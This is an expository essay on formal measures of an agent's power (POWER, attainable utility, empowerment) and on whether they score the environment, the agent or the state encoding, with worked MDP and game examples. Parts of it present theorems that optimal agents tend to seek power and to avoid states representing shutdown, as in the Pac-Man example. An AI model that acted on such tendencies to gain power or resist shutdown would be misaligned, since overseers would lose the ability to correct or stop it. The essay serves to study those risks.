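# Whether formal measures of power describe the environment or the agent

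## The three measures and the question about them

In the theory of decision-making, a measure of power is a formula that assigns a number to an agent's position according to how much the agent could bring about from there. Three such measures recur in the literature. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines POWER as an average of how well the agent could do across many possible goals. Attainable utility is how well it could do at one particular goal. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, doesn't depend on goals. It is the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can pass to its own later sensor readings.

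All three measures score the best an agent could do with the actions open to it, which raises the question of whether two agents of very different skill should get the same score when they are in the same place with the same controls. A grandmaster and a beginner facing the same chess position have the same legal moves and the same set of games that could follow. A commentator who calls the position winning is describing the board, and means it whichever of them is playing. Someone betting on the result would want to know who is playing. Both are sensible ways to talk about what could happen from that position, and it isn't obvious that one number can serve both.

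The measures also serve different purposes. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) observe that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. They hypothesize that organisms keep their options open as a stand-in for a fitness that they can't calculate. Turner, Smith and colleagues wanted to clarify a debate about whether highly intelligent artificial agents would tend to seek power, and they modelled "highly intelligent" as "follows an optimal policy". The chess problem doesn't arise for such an agent, because it does as well as anyone could, but it does arise for all others, including most machines. Turner and colleagues caution that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments.

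### Affordance and capability

The commentator's reading and the friend's reading need names, and the psychologist Gibson supplied one in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception. He coined the noun "affordance" from the verb "to afford". The affordances of an environment are what it offers an animal, for good or ill. A flat, rigid, knee-high surface affords sitting, but knee height differs between a child and an adult, so the same ledge can be a seat for one and not the other. A five-inch cube affords grasping by a human hand, but a ten-inch cube doesn't.

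Gibson's account of affordances is a problem for anyone who hopes to credit a power score to the environment alone. He denied that the scales and units of physics could measure an affordance, because an affordance is relative to a body. He wrote that it "points both ways, to the environment and to the observer". But he did not make affordances depend on use, and he thought the world might contain many that no animal had yet taken up. On this account, whether a cube affords picking up depends on the size of a person's hand, not on whether the person has ever thought of picking it up.

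AI auditors have since adopted the word "affordance". *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024), from Apollo Research in London, defines an AI system's affordances as the environmental resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world, such as internet access. The system's absolute capabilities are all the behaviours it could show under any hypothetical set of affordances, and its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. A trained chat model in cold storage is absolutely capable of chatting, but it isn't contextually capable of chatting until someone loads and runs it. The paper calls absolute capabilities and affordances orthogonal. For example, an operator who connects a model to the web expands what it can do now but doesn't change its absolute capabilities.

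Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a language model that may be unable to add two six-digit numbers but can browse to a calculator that adds them. They class the addition as a "reachable" capability, meaning something the system could do after first gaining further affordances. But thinking to look for a calculator takes skill, so an agent's capabilities partly determine which affordances it will end up with. Capabilities and affordances are therefore easier to separate at a single moment than over time.

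Philosophers make a related distinction between generic and specific abilities. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) illustrates it with baseball. "Jian can hit a home run" is a generic claim, while "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is a specific one, tied to a particular time. Jian keeps the generic ability even when there is no bat in the house.

For a measure of power, an affordance is a possibility for action that a situation offers an agent, whether or not the agent can find or use it. Capability is what the agent's own knowledge, search and skill let it achieve with the affordances it has. This is narrower than the auditors' absolute capability, which also covers affordances the system lacks. The agent's body and controls count as part of its affordances. In the chess case, both players have the same affordances because every legal move is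 open to both, but the beginner has less capability.

### Decision processes, policies and value

These measures are usually defined on a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A robot in a corridor of five squares makes a small MDP. The squares are the states, and the actions are "left", "right" and "wait". If the floor is slippery and one step in ten fails, the probabilities include that failure.

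A *reward function* represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. The robot's reward function might assign 1 to the easternmost square and 0 to every other square.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always go right" and "always wait" are both policies.

The *discount rate*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81 now. An agent with γ near 0 cares about little beyond the next step, and one with γ near 1 is very patient.

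The *optimal value* of a state, for a given reward function, is the most discounted reward that any policy can collect from there. If the robot is two squares from the eastern end of a dry floor and γ is 0.9, the best policy is to go right twice and then stay, which earns 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + …, or 8.1 in total. The optimal value of that square is 8.1 even for a robot that always waits and so earns nothing.

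Most of the dispute is about that last point. The maximum is taken over every mathematically possible policy, including any that the agent could not find, store or carry out. Chess against a fixed opponent, for example, has a best policy for the player and an optimal value for each position, although nobody has worked them out.

### Attainable utility and POWER

Attainable utility is the simplest of the three measures, because it is just optimal value under another name. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use the term for the optimal value function of a chosen reward function. If V(s, R) stands for the optimal value of state s under reward function R, then:

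Attainable utility of R at s = V(s, R)

Attainable utility rises and falls as the agent moves and the world changes. Someone who goes hiking can't reach the airport as quickly, so the hike lowers the attainable utility of catching a flight. A factory robot that spills paint lowers the attainable utility of every goal that involves a clean floor. The three researchers make an agent cautious by penalising actions that change its attainable utility for a set of auxiliary goals.

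POWER generalises optimal value from one goal to many. It starts from what philosophers call the dispositional view, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value captures the ability to achieve one goal, so Turner, Smith and colleagues reasoned that the average of optimal values over a distribution of goals should capture the ability to achieve a range of them. They make two corrections to this average and call a state powerful when the result is high.

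The plain average has two defects. It includes the reward at the state where the agent already stands, which the agent can do nothing about. And it tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because an infinitely patient agent adds up infinitely many rewards. So they subtract the present reward and multiply by a scaling factor:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

The factor (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights on future rewards add up to 1. Rewards from the next step onward carry the weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). For each goal, the result is a weighted mean of the agent's future rewards, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does. On the corridor robot's square, the present reward is 0 and the optimal value is 8.1, so the result is 8.1 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.9. This is the mean of one step at 0, with weight 0.1, and all the later steps at 1,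 with total weight 0.9.

A state's POWER is at most the expected value of the highest reward in the environment. Turner and colleagues prove that a state reaches this maximum if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and can stay in whichever state it picks. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected highest reward among N states is N/(N + 1). The maximum is therefore 1/2 with one state, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three, and each added state raises it by less.

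POWER is attainable utility averaged over the *goal distribution*, with the present reward subtracted and the result rescaled. The goal distribution is a probability distribution over reward functions, and someone has to supply it before the average is defined. If it puts all its weight on a single reward function, POWER is the attainable utility of that function, apart from the same subtraction and rescaling. Any claim about whose ability attainable utility measures will therefore tend to apply to POWER too.

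### Empowerment

Empowerment comes from a different field, the theory of communication. It builds on three ideas, which a lamp with a switch can illustrate.

*Entropy* is uncertainty, measured in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and the result of a toss with a two-headed coin has none. *Mutual information* is how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to set the switch up or down, and the switch controls the lamp. Seeing the lamp then reveals the setting, so the mutual information between switch and lamp is one bit. It is zero if the bulb is dead, and also if the person always leaves the switch up, because then there is no uncertainty about the lamp to reduce.

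*Channel capacity* removes that last dependence on habit. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) defines it as the largest mutual information available when the channel is fixed and the distribution of inputs can be chosen freely. The lamp's capacity is one bit even for the person who never touches the switch. If bad wiring makes the lamp do the opposite of what the switch is set to one time in ten, the capacity drops to about 0.53 bits.

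Klyubin and colleagues applied this to an agent by treating its own body and surroundings as the channel. The actions go in and the later sensor reading comes out. With A for the action, or the sequence of actions, and O for what the agent senses afterwards:

Empowerment(s) = the maximum, over all probability distributions for A, of the mutual information between A and O, starting from s

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) describes the original version of empowerment, in which the agent commits to n actions in advance and the observation comes directly after the last one. Capdepuy's later version lets the agent react to what it sees along the way. Because O is a sensor reading, empowerment is a joint measure of how much the agent can change and how much of that change it can perceive. For example, a lever that moves something the agent can never detect adds nothing to the agent's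 empowerment.

Salge and colleagues show that in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct sensor states the agent can reach. An agent whose actions change nothing can reach only one sensor state and has zero bits of empowerment, while an agent that can put its sensors into any of eight states has three bits.

The standard illustration is a maze where the agent has five actions: a step in each compass direction, or no move. Over five steps there are 3,125 possible action sequences. If the agent senses its own location and has open floor on every side, those sequences lead to only 61 different squares, so its empowerment is about 5.9 bits. At the closed end of a long corridor one square wide, they lead to only six squares, and its empowerment is about 2.6 bits. When actions have random outcomes, counting squares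 no longer works, and the iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum instead.

As with optimal value, the maximum here has little to do with what the agent does. Salge and colleagues point out that the calculation assumes a controller free to choose any action, and that the distribution that achieves the capacity differs from the one that governs the agent's behaviour, even when the agent seeks out empowered states. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes the same point about its own version, which measures the empowerment of a human whom a robot is trying to help. It describes the maximising behaviour as "a device for scoring the state" and not a model of what the human will do.

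### The same states under all three measures

The formulas can give different results, as a small environment from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* shows. Three of its states matter here, and every action in it has a deterministic outcome.

The first is a dead end that the agent can never leave. Another, the left state, has a neighbour. The agent can stay in the left state as long as it likes or step across to the neighbour, but from there it has to step back on the next turn. The right state also has a neighbour, and the agent can stay in either of the two as long as it likes. The agent can't move between the left pair and the right pair.

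Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each possible set of rewards is a goal, and POWER averages over all of them.

At the dead end, the agent has no choice and collects the same reward at every step. That reward is a single uniform draw with an average of 1/2, so POWER there is 1/2.

At the right state, the agent compares two rewards, goes to the better one and stays there. From the next step onward, it receives the larger of two uniform draws, which averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate.

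Let x be the left state's reward and y its neighbour's. If x is larger, the agent stays put and its discounted mean reward is x. If y is larger, the best it can do is alternate between the two states, starting with y, which gives a discounted mean of (y + γx)/(1 + γ). Both cases equal (m + γx)/(1 + γ), where m is the larger of the two rewards. On average m is 2/3 and x is 1/2, so the left state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, this lies between the POWER of the dead end and that of the right state.

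If the agent can sense exactly which state it is in, its empowerment here is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can reach. From the dead end it can reach only one state in one step, so its empowerment is 0 bits. From either the left or the right state it can reach two, which gives 1 bit. The left and right states tie at every horizon, because an agent starting from either one has two states it could be in after any number of steps.

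Calculating attainable utility requires specifying a goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues consider a reward function that gives a reward of 1 in each of the two left-hand states and 0 everywhere else. Its optimal value is 1/(1 − γ) at the left state, or 10 when γ is 0.9, and 0 at the other two.

| State | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 | Empowerment | Attainable utility of "be on the left", γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
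| Dead end | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Left | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 | 1 bit | 10 |
| Right | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1 bit | 0 |

The measures differ in scale as well as in how they rank states. A dead end has zero empowerment, but its POWER is 1/2, because an agent stuck there still collects the reward there. A POWER value is informative only when compared with the POWER of other states under the same goal distribution, so Turner and colleagues define power-seeking in relative terms, as one action leading to more POWER than another.

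Left and right tie on empowerment because it depends only on where the agent could be at the end of the horizon, and from the left state the agent could be in either place. The agent can't stay in the neighbouring state, but that is a disadvantage only if it has a reason to stay. Some goals give it one, so the left state has lower POWER. As γ approaches 0, its POWER rises towards 2/3 and the gap closes, since an agent that cares only about the next step loses nothing by having to leave on the step after. As γ approaches 1, the left state's POWER falls towards 7/12, about 0.58, and the gap is at its widest.

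A different version of empowerment would break the tie. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig compute the capacity from actions to the whole sequence of states, or trajectory, instead of the last state alone. In a deterministic world this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. Over two steps the left state allows three trajectories (stay twice, stay and then cross, cross and come back) and the right state allows four, so the scores are about 1.58 bits and 2 bits. Over three, four and five steps, the left state allows 5, 8 and 13 trajectories and the right state allows 8, 16 and 32. Turner and colleagues had suggested a similar fix, though they still judged POWER the better fit for MDPs. Part of the disagreement in this example therefore comes from the choice to measure only the last state, and a defender of empowerment can fairly say that the tie is not a deep objection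 to it.

The rest of the disagreement is harder to repair because the empowerment formula contains no goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared their trajectory version of empowerment with a goal-based measure, which starts from the probability that a person would attain each of a family of goals if they were pursuing it. In simulations of random environments that last a single step, the two scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. That rate may not hold in structured environments, which are very different. Their goal-based measure also differs from POWER, because it uses a given model of how the person behaves, while POWER assumes optimal behavior. Still, the result is evidence that a score for influence and a score for getting what one wants can rank states differently, even in environments that weren't designed to make them disagree.

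Two agents in the right state can differ in skill. Suppose one knows both of its options, while the other has never discovered that it can step across, so it stays where it is whatever its goal. Averaged over goals, the uninformed agent collects 1/2 per step, the same as it would at the dead end. Yet the state's POWER is 2/3 for both agents, and its empowerment is 1 bit for both. Turner, Smith and colleagues noticed this problem and defined a variant, suboptimal POWER, that uses the policies a particular agent would find instead of the optimal ones. For empowerment, *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent could have in principle from the control it believes it has, and reserves the name "true empowerment" for what the agent can actually do.

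## The view that the measures describe the environment

Two agents of different skill have the same POWER and the same empowerment when they are in the same state. This is a defect only if the measures are meant to describe the agents, and there is a good case that they aren't. On this view, the measures describe what a state offers, much as a hill's gradient describes the hill and not the cyclist.

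### Changing the planner and keeping the controls

The main support for the view comes from a replacement test. The agent is replaced with another that has the same actions available, with the same effects, and the score is calculated again. If the score changes, it described the agent at least in part.

Calculating POWER requires a state, the transition probabilities, a goal distribution and a discount rate, but not the policy that the agent actually follows. The right state of the small environment therefore scored 2/3 both for the agent that knew its options and for the one that didn't.

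Turner and colleagues also write the maximum in a form that makes it easier to see why the agent is missing. Any policy, followed from a given state, spreads the agent's discounted time over the states it visits. With γ at 0.9 there are 10 units of time to spread, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the dead end, every policy puts all 10 units on the dead end. From the left state, the agent can stay for all 10 units, or alternate between that state and its neighbour, which puts about 5.3 units on the left state and 4.7 on the neighbour. From the right state, the agent can do the equivalent of either, or cross over at once and stay there, which puts 1 unit on the right state and 9 on its neighbour.

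Each of these lists is a *visit distribution*, and Turner and colleagues treat the set of them as the agent's available options. An option's value for a goal is the time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there, summed over all states, and the goal's optimal value is the largest of these totals. The transition probabilities alone determine the set of options, and the goal determines which option is best. No step of the calculation depends on the agent's intelligence.

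On this view, empowerment also describes the environment. Salge and colleagues require the channel from actions to sensors to be causal, so an experimenter has to find it by setting the action from outside and recording what the sensors register. Watching the agent act on its own isn't enough. Someone who always switches on a lamp at dusk produces a perfect correlation between the switch and the street lights, which the switch doesn't control. Setting the switch at arbitrary times removes both that correlation and the influence of the person's habits. Taking the maximum over action distributions doesn't bring the habits back, since the maximum isn't a model of what the person does.

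Empowerment researchers often treat the measure as describing the environment. Salge and colleagues call it a pseudo-utility that assigns a value to each state in the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it as "how much influence the environment affords". The examples Salge and colleagues take from Klyubin's original work are money in a bank account, social status in a group of chimpanzees, and the sugar concentration around a bacterium, all features of an organism's circumstances.

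The test is informative because some measures of power fail it. The goal-based measure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare with empowerment fails because it depends on how the person behaves. If a clumsier person takes over the same controls, the score drops.

POWER still includes a planner, which the formula assumes is perfect, so one reply is that the score describes an ideal agent in the environment. This is correct as algebra, since putting another planner into the same formula gives suboptimal POWER. But it does little to weaken the environment view, because many ordinary properties assume an ideal user. The length of the shortest route between two towns is a fact about the road network, even if no driver has ever found that route. The reply does show that "what the environment offers" has to mean what it offers to someone who already has a perfect map. The test also takes the list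 of states and actions as given, and listing them differently could change the score with the same planner in the same world.

### Copies in the state graph

Turner and colleagues' best-known results are theorems about when optimal policies tend to seek power, and the theorems' conditions are on environments. The small environment, which has eight states, illustrates the main theorem. From a starting state the agent can go into the dead end, left to a junction, or right to another junction. Each junction leads to either state of a pair on its side. The two sides differ only in that the agent can stay in one state of the right pair but can't stay in the matching state of the left pair.

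Going left therefore gives the agent four options. It can enter the pair at either state, and then either settle in the left state or alternate between the two forever. Going right gives it the mirror images of those four and two more, which end with the agent settled in the neighbour, reached either directly or through the right state. Turner and colleagues say that one set of options *contains a copy* of another when swapping some states for others turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. Here, the options on the right contain a copy of those on the left, because swapping each state on the left for its counterpart on the right turns every left option into a right one.

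The copy is enough to prove that the right state has at least as much POWER as the left state for most goals. Take any goal that makes the left state worth more, and swap the rewards of the two sides. The right state now has every option the left state had, with the same rewards, so it is worth at least what the left state was worth before. The left state now has the right state's old rewards but fewer options, so it is worth no more than the right state was before. The right state is therefore worth more under the swapped goal. Swapping turns every goal that favours the left state into one that favours the right, and never turns two goals into the same one, so goals that favour the left are never the majority.

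Twenty-eight goals give a reward of 1 to two of the eight states and 0 to the others. Suppose POWER puts all its weight on one of these goals at a time, with γ strictly between 0 and 1.

- Nine goals reward something in the left pair and nothing in the right pair, so the left state has more POWER.
- Nine more are the mirror images of these, and the right state has more.
- Six goals reward neither pair, and both states score 0.
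- Four goals reward one state in each pair. Two of them produce a tie. In the other two, the left-hand reward is in the neighbour, which the agent can visit only every other step, and the right state has more POWER.

The right state comes out ahead in 11 cases and behind in 9, with 8 ties. The theorem covers any bounded goal distribution, not only single goals. In the theorem, "most" refers to the rearrangements of a goal's rewards among the states, and this way of counting needs its own defence. A companion result shows that, from the starting state, going right leads to at least as much POWER as going left for most goals, and is also optimal for most goals.

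Someone applying Turner and colleagues' theorems only has to inspect the state graph, and could do so before anybody had built an agent. Turner and colleagues say one reason to want such results is to reason about future agents whose details are still unknown. They attribute the tendency to seek power to "certain graphical symmetries" in the environment, in answer to critics who suspect that people worried about power-seeking machines are projecting human drives onto them.

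Exact copies are hard to find in larger environments, because irregular randomness tends to spoil them. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a more widely applicable version for very patient agents, which care only about long-run average reward and so only about where they can end up. They illustrate it with Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but dropping the usual scoring. A ghost stands just to the left of the player. Going left leads to a single frozen game-over screen, while the other directions leave thousands of possible endings open. The game-over screen is the best ending under some reward functions, but another ending is better under most, so the best policy for most goals is not to go left. The same argument applies to any agent whose designers represent shutdown as a state that it can't leave.

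These theorems combine a fact about the environment with an assumption that the agent acts optimally, so they do not directly apply to agents that plan badly. The environment view concerns only the fact about the environment.

Optimal agents can be more likely to move to a state with less POWER, so POWER doesn't reliably predict where they will go. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a patient agent can move north, to a state with POWER of 3/4, or north-east, to one with POWER of 2/3. The agent can reach three possible final states from the northern state, and two of those three from the north-eastern one. Yet going north-east is optimal for two-thirds of goals, since going north is a detour unless the third final state is the best. This is a problem for reading POWER as a description of an agent's inclinations, but it is what one would expect if POWER scores places.

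### Holding the agent fixed instead

A measure built the other way round helps to show what is distinctive about POWER. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formalism the agent is a function, π, that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. The environment, μ, takes the same history and returns an observation and a reward. Universal intelligence is a weighted sum of how well one agent does in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

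Universal intelligence of π = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and Legg and Hutter include only environments in which that total can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments count for more. The formula doesn't take a maximum over policies, so replacing the agent generally changes the score.

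Legg and Hutter give a guessing game as an example of a small environment. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the best guess is always 1, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, the best guess is 2, which is right 81% of the time. The table gives the average winnings per round, in dollars, for three players and for the best possible play.

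| Player | Fair coins | Biased coins |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always guesses 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Learns the bias from the results, in the long run | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Best possible play | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Universal intelligence is calculated along a player's row. The learner scores higher than the player who always guesses 1 because it can handle both kinds of coin. Legg and Hutter make the same point with chess: Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, but IBM's Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. POWER and attainable utility use only the bottom row, so both would be higher for the biased game and the same for all three players.

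POWER averages over goals and universal intelligence over environments, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. In Legg and Hutter's framework, reward is part of what the agent perceives, so the environment defines the goal. In their terms, the many reward functions in POWER's average are many environments with the same layout. The main difference between the two measures is where they take the maximum. POWER uses the best policy for each goal separately and then averages the results, as if the agent knew from the start which goal it had and how the world worked. Universal intelligence scores one agent across all the environments, and the agent has to discover in each what earns a reward. The POWER formula requires a fixed and known environment, whereas *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Legg and Hutter, denies that intelligence is the ability to deal with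 such an environment.

Universal intelligence does not describe the agent alone, because its value depends on how much weight each environment gets, just as POWER depends on the goal distribution. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the definition still works with a smaller class of environments. Changing the class can change how agents rank. With only biased coins, guessing at random beats always guessing 1, but with only fair coins the order reverses. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) accordingly classes Legg and Hutter's definition as one of intelligence as a relationship between agent and environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also describes the measure as purely theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

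### When the environment contains other planners

Opponents, colleagues and assistants plan, unlike hills and slippery floors, and their skill affects what anyone else can achieve. This makes it harder to say what the environment is.

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a write-up of a project that Turner mentored, extends POWER to this case. The setting is a Bayesian game, in which each player first receives a private type that fixes their goal, and then all the players act without seeing one another's moves. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, for each type the player might have. The definition holds everybody else's strategy fixed and maximises over one player's actions:

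POWER of a player = the average, over the player's possible goals, of the highest expected reward that any of the player's actions can earn against the others' strategies

Stavrianos uses a team project to explain how POWER depends on other people. A member's POWER is highest if the teammates carry out all of the member's instructions and lowest if they sabotage the work. Usually the teammates pursue their own goals, and the member's POWER falls somewhere in between.

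Turner described in a comment on the post how he arrived at this. POWER scores the current state in an MDP, and in a game that people play only once, what the other players will do takes the place of that state. He first thought of assuming that everyone else would try to minimise whatever the player wanted, but decided that this wasn't quite right. The assumption is clearly too pessimistic for teammates.

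The consequences of this view look strangest in chess. Stavrianos observes that in a game between two beginners both have the power to win, because perfect play by either would beat the other. They can't both win, so their scores add up to more than the total reward available. He proves that in every constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their POWER scores add up to at least that total. This is because a player's POWER is at least what the player actually earns, and equals those earnings only if the player is already making the best reply to the others. The scores add up to exactly the total if and only if every player is making a best reply, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

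In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Anna wins 1 if the choices match, and Ben wins 1 if they don't.

| Anna's strategy | Ben's strategy | Anna's POWER | Ben's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tails | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Random | Always heads | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Random | Random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the first row Anna loses every round, yet her POWER is 1 because she would win every round if she switched to heads. When she starts choosing at random, she no longer loses every round, but her POWER stays at 1. Ben's drops from 1 to 1/2 because he can no longer exploit a predictable opponent. Stavrianos writes in a reply to a comment that, in general, improving your play has no effect on your own POWER and lowers your opponents'.

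This gives an odd answer about the grandmaster and the beginner in a level position. The grandmaster's POWER is the result that perfect play would get against the beginner, which is excellent. The beginner's POWER is the result that perfect play would get against the grandmaster, which is presumably worse, though better than anything the beginner will manage. So the grandmaster gets the higher score, but only because the beginner plays badly. If a second beginner takes over the grandmaster's side, that side's POWER stays the same and the other side's goes up, because each player's skill affects only the opponent's score.

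The environment view can accommodate this. Once the other players' strategies are fixed, they affect a player just as transition probabilities do. In the corridor, a robot faces the same MDP whether its steps fail one time in ten because the floor is slippery or because a bystander pushes it back. A player's own planning still doesn't affect that player's score, so POWER passes the replacement test in games as well.

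Here the environment has to include the opponent, which it didn't for the hill. The board position alone doesn't determine a player's POWER, because the same position gets a different score against a different opponent. A commentator who calls a position winning normally means that it wins against the best defence, which is close to the definition that Turner gave up. Under the definition he and Stavrianos adopted, the score depends on who is defending. Calculating it also takes more information, and one commenter on the post objected that working out the other players' strategies is a new and difficult problem.

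Empowerment depends on other agents in the same way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average the helping robot's actions into the channel before maximising over the human's. In one of their examples, the human has three steps and the robot decides which of the human's controls work. If the robot enables a board of seven switches, the human can flip one switch or none at each step. That gives eight choices per step, or 9 bits in total. If the robot instead enables the controls that lead to four outcomes, the human can bring about any one of the four at any of the three steps, or none at all. That gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. Only the robot's policy differs between the two cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56% of randomly generated environments.

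A definition that holds the other players' strategies fixed leaves out advantages that come from changing those strategies. Turner gives the example of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel can force the other to swerve, and so gains an advantage by giving up an option. Turner accepts that some decision-makers may be especially good at this kind of commitment and that it gives them a sort of power over others, but he puts it outside the scope of the definition, which he wants for studying competition over resources. Commitment is a difficult case for the environment view because the advantage comes from what one planner believes about another.

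## The view that the measures describe the interface

The replacement test swaps the planner and keeps the list of states and actions fixed, but a modeller has to choose that list. A modeller could describe a room by the positions of its furniture, the position of every atom, or a photograph taken from the doorway, and each description gives a different MDP. If a power score changes with this choice, it at least partly describes the *interface*, the encoding of states and actions through which an agent interacts with its environment.

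### Where the states and actions come from

Several people told Turner that his power-seeking theorems rest on subjective modelling decisions. He once thought so too, but argues against this view in the post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*.

His argument starts from what a trained policy physically does, which is to take in an observation, such as a camera image, and output an action, such as a number that a computer passes to a motor. Whoever builds the agent chooses the format of both. If what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and on its latest action, then the two formats define the states and actions, the world's dynamics determine the transition probabilities, and the modeller has nothing left to decide.

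That supposition can fail. A photograph of a rolling ball doesn't show which way the ball is rolling, so an agent that gets one photograph at a time can't predict the next from the current one. Giving it two photographs in a row would solve the problem, but that changes the state encoding. Turner thinks his point also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, though the post doesn't argue for this.

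His test case is Pac-Man. His earlier post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, treated the game screen as the state, so the game-over screen was a single state. A critic could propose that the ghost secretly stands for "5 googolplex" different end states (a googolplex is 10^(10^100)). Dying would then lead to far more endings than surviving, and the theorems would predict that optimal players tend to run into the ghost.

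Turner replies that this is a checkable claim about the agent's encoding, and that it is false. For it to be true, the agent's input would have to be able to take a googolplex of different values after the player's death, and it would have to be possible to write reward functions that tell all those endings apart. A screen with a million pixels and 16.8 million colours can display only about 10^7,200,000 different images, far fewer than a googolplex.

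The critics are right that the number of states matters. Suppose that in a game, dying leads to one ending and surviving leads to a choice of three. The rewards for the endings are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent is so patient that only the ending counts. Dying is optimal for one goal in four. If dying instead led to a choice of nine versions of the game-over screen, it would be optimal for nine goals in twelve.

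Relabelling death as many endings makes dying optimal for more goals only if the player's actions can select among them. If the game picked one of them at random, and there were very many, the expected reward for dying would be close to 1/2 for almost every goal. Dying would then be optimal only when the other three endings were all worth less than that, which happens for one goal in eight.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates Turner and colleagues' theorem about copies as a tendency to move into the larger of two regions. The encoding determines how many states each region has, and therefore which region is larger.

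### The unread blog

Turner's post quotes a harder objection from the commenter ofer. In ofer's example, a student records every action they take in a blog that no one reads, and a modeller includes the blog's text in the state. Situations that were previously the same state are now different states if the student reached them by different actions. The state graph becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every fork, and ofer concludes that every state has the same POWER.

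In a small example game, the agent has two actions, "left" and "right". Going left from the start leads to a dead end, where neither action does anything. Going right leads to a fork, where each action leads to a different exit. The game ends after two moves, and the agent stays where it is. Without the blog there are five states: the start, the dead end, the fork and the two exits.

With the blog there are seven states. An agent in the dead end still can't go anywhere, but it can finish with the record "left, left" or "left, right", which are now different states. The table gives POWER for a very patient agent, again with independent uniform rewards.

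| Position | POWER without the blog | POWER with the blog |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Dead end, after one move | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Fork, after one move | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Any final state | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Without the blog, going right leads to more POWER and is optimal for two-thirds of goals. With the blog, the two moves lead to equal POWER, and each is optimal for half of the goals. The left and right subtrees are then copies of each other, so neither move has an advantage under Turner and colleagues' theorem.

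In this tree, states at the same depth have equal POWER, provided that every branch is equally long, but states at different depths do not. A patient agent with d moves left can choose among 2^d endings, so its POWER is 2^d/(2^d + 1), which is 4/5 with two moves left, 2/3 with one and 1/2 with none. All states would have equal POWER only if the tree never ended, because each state would then have the same endless tree below it. Turner and colleagues define POWER only for finite MDPs, which rules out an endless tree. But the objection doesn't need equality everywhere, since power-seeking compares the actions available at one state, and in this tree those actions always tie.

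Turner replies in the discussion below the post that such a log would have to be supernatural, because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after something in the world has destroyed the agent. A security camera doesn't do that, since a dead agent can't affect what the camera films. If the record in the small game stopped at the dead end, that position would be a single state with POWER 1/2 again, and going right would regain its advantage.

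ofer replies that the record could be an ordinary part of a complicated world. In a deterministic world that can also run in reverse, the exact present state is enough to work out every past action, except where two actions had identical effects. Such a world contains an action log even though nobody keeps one. And an agent that is effectively dead needn't stop leaving traces. A robot locked in a box can't influence anything outside, but it can still move around inside, and its movements are part of the state.

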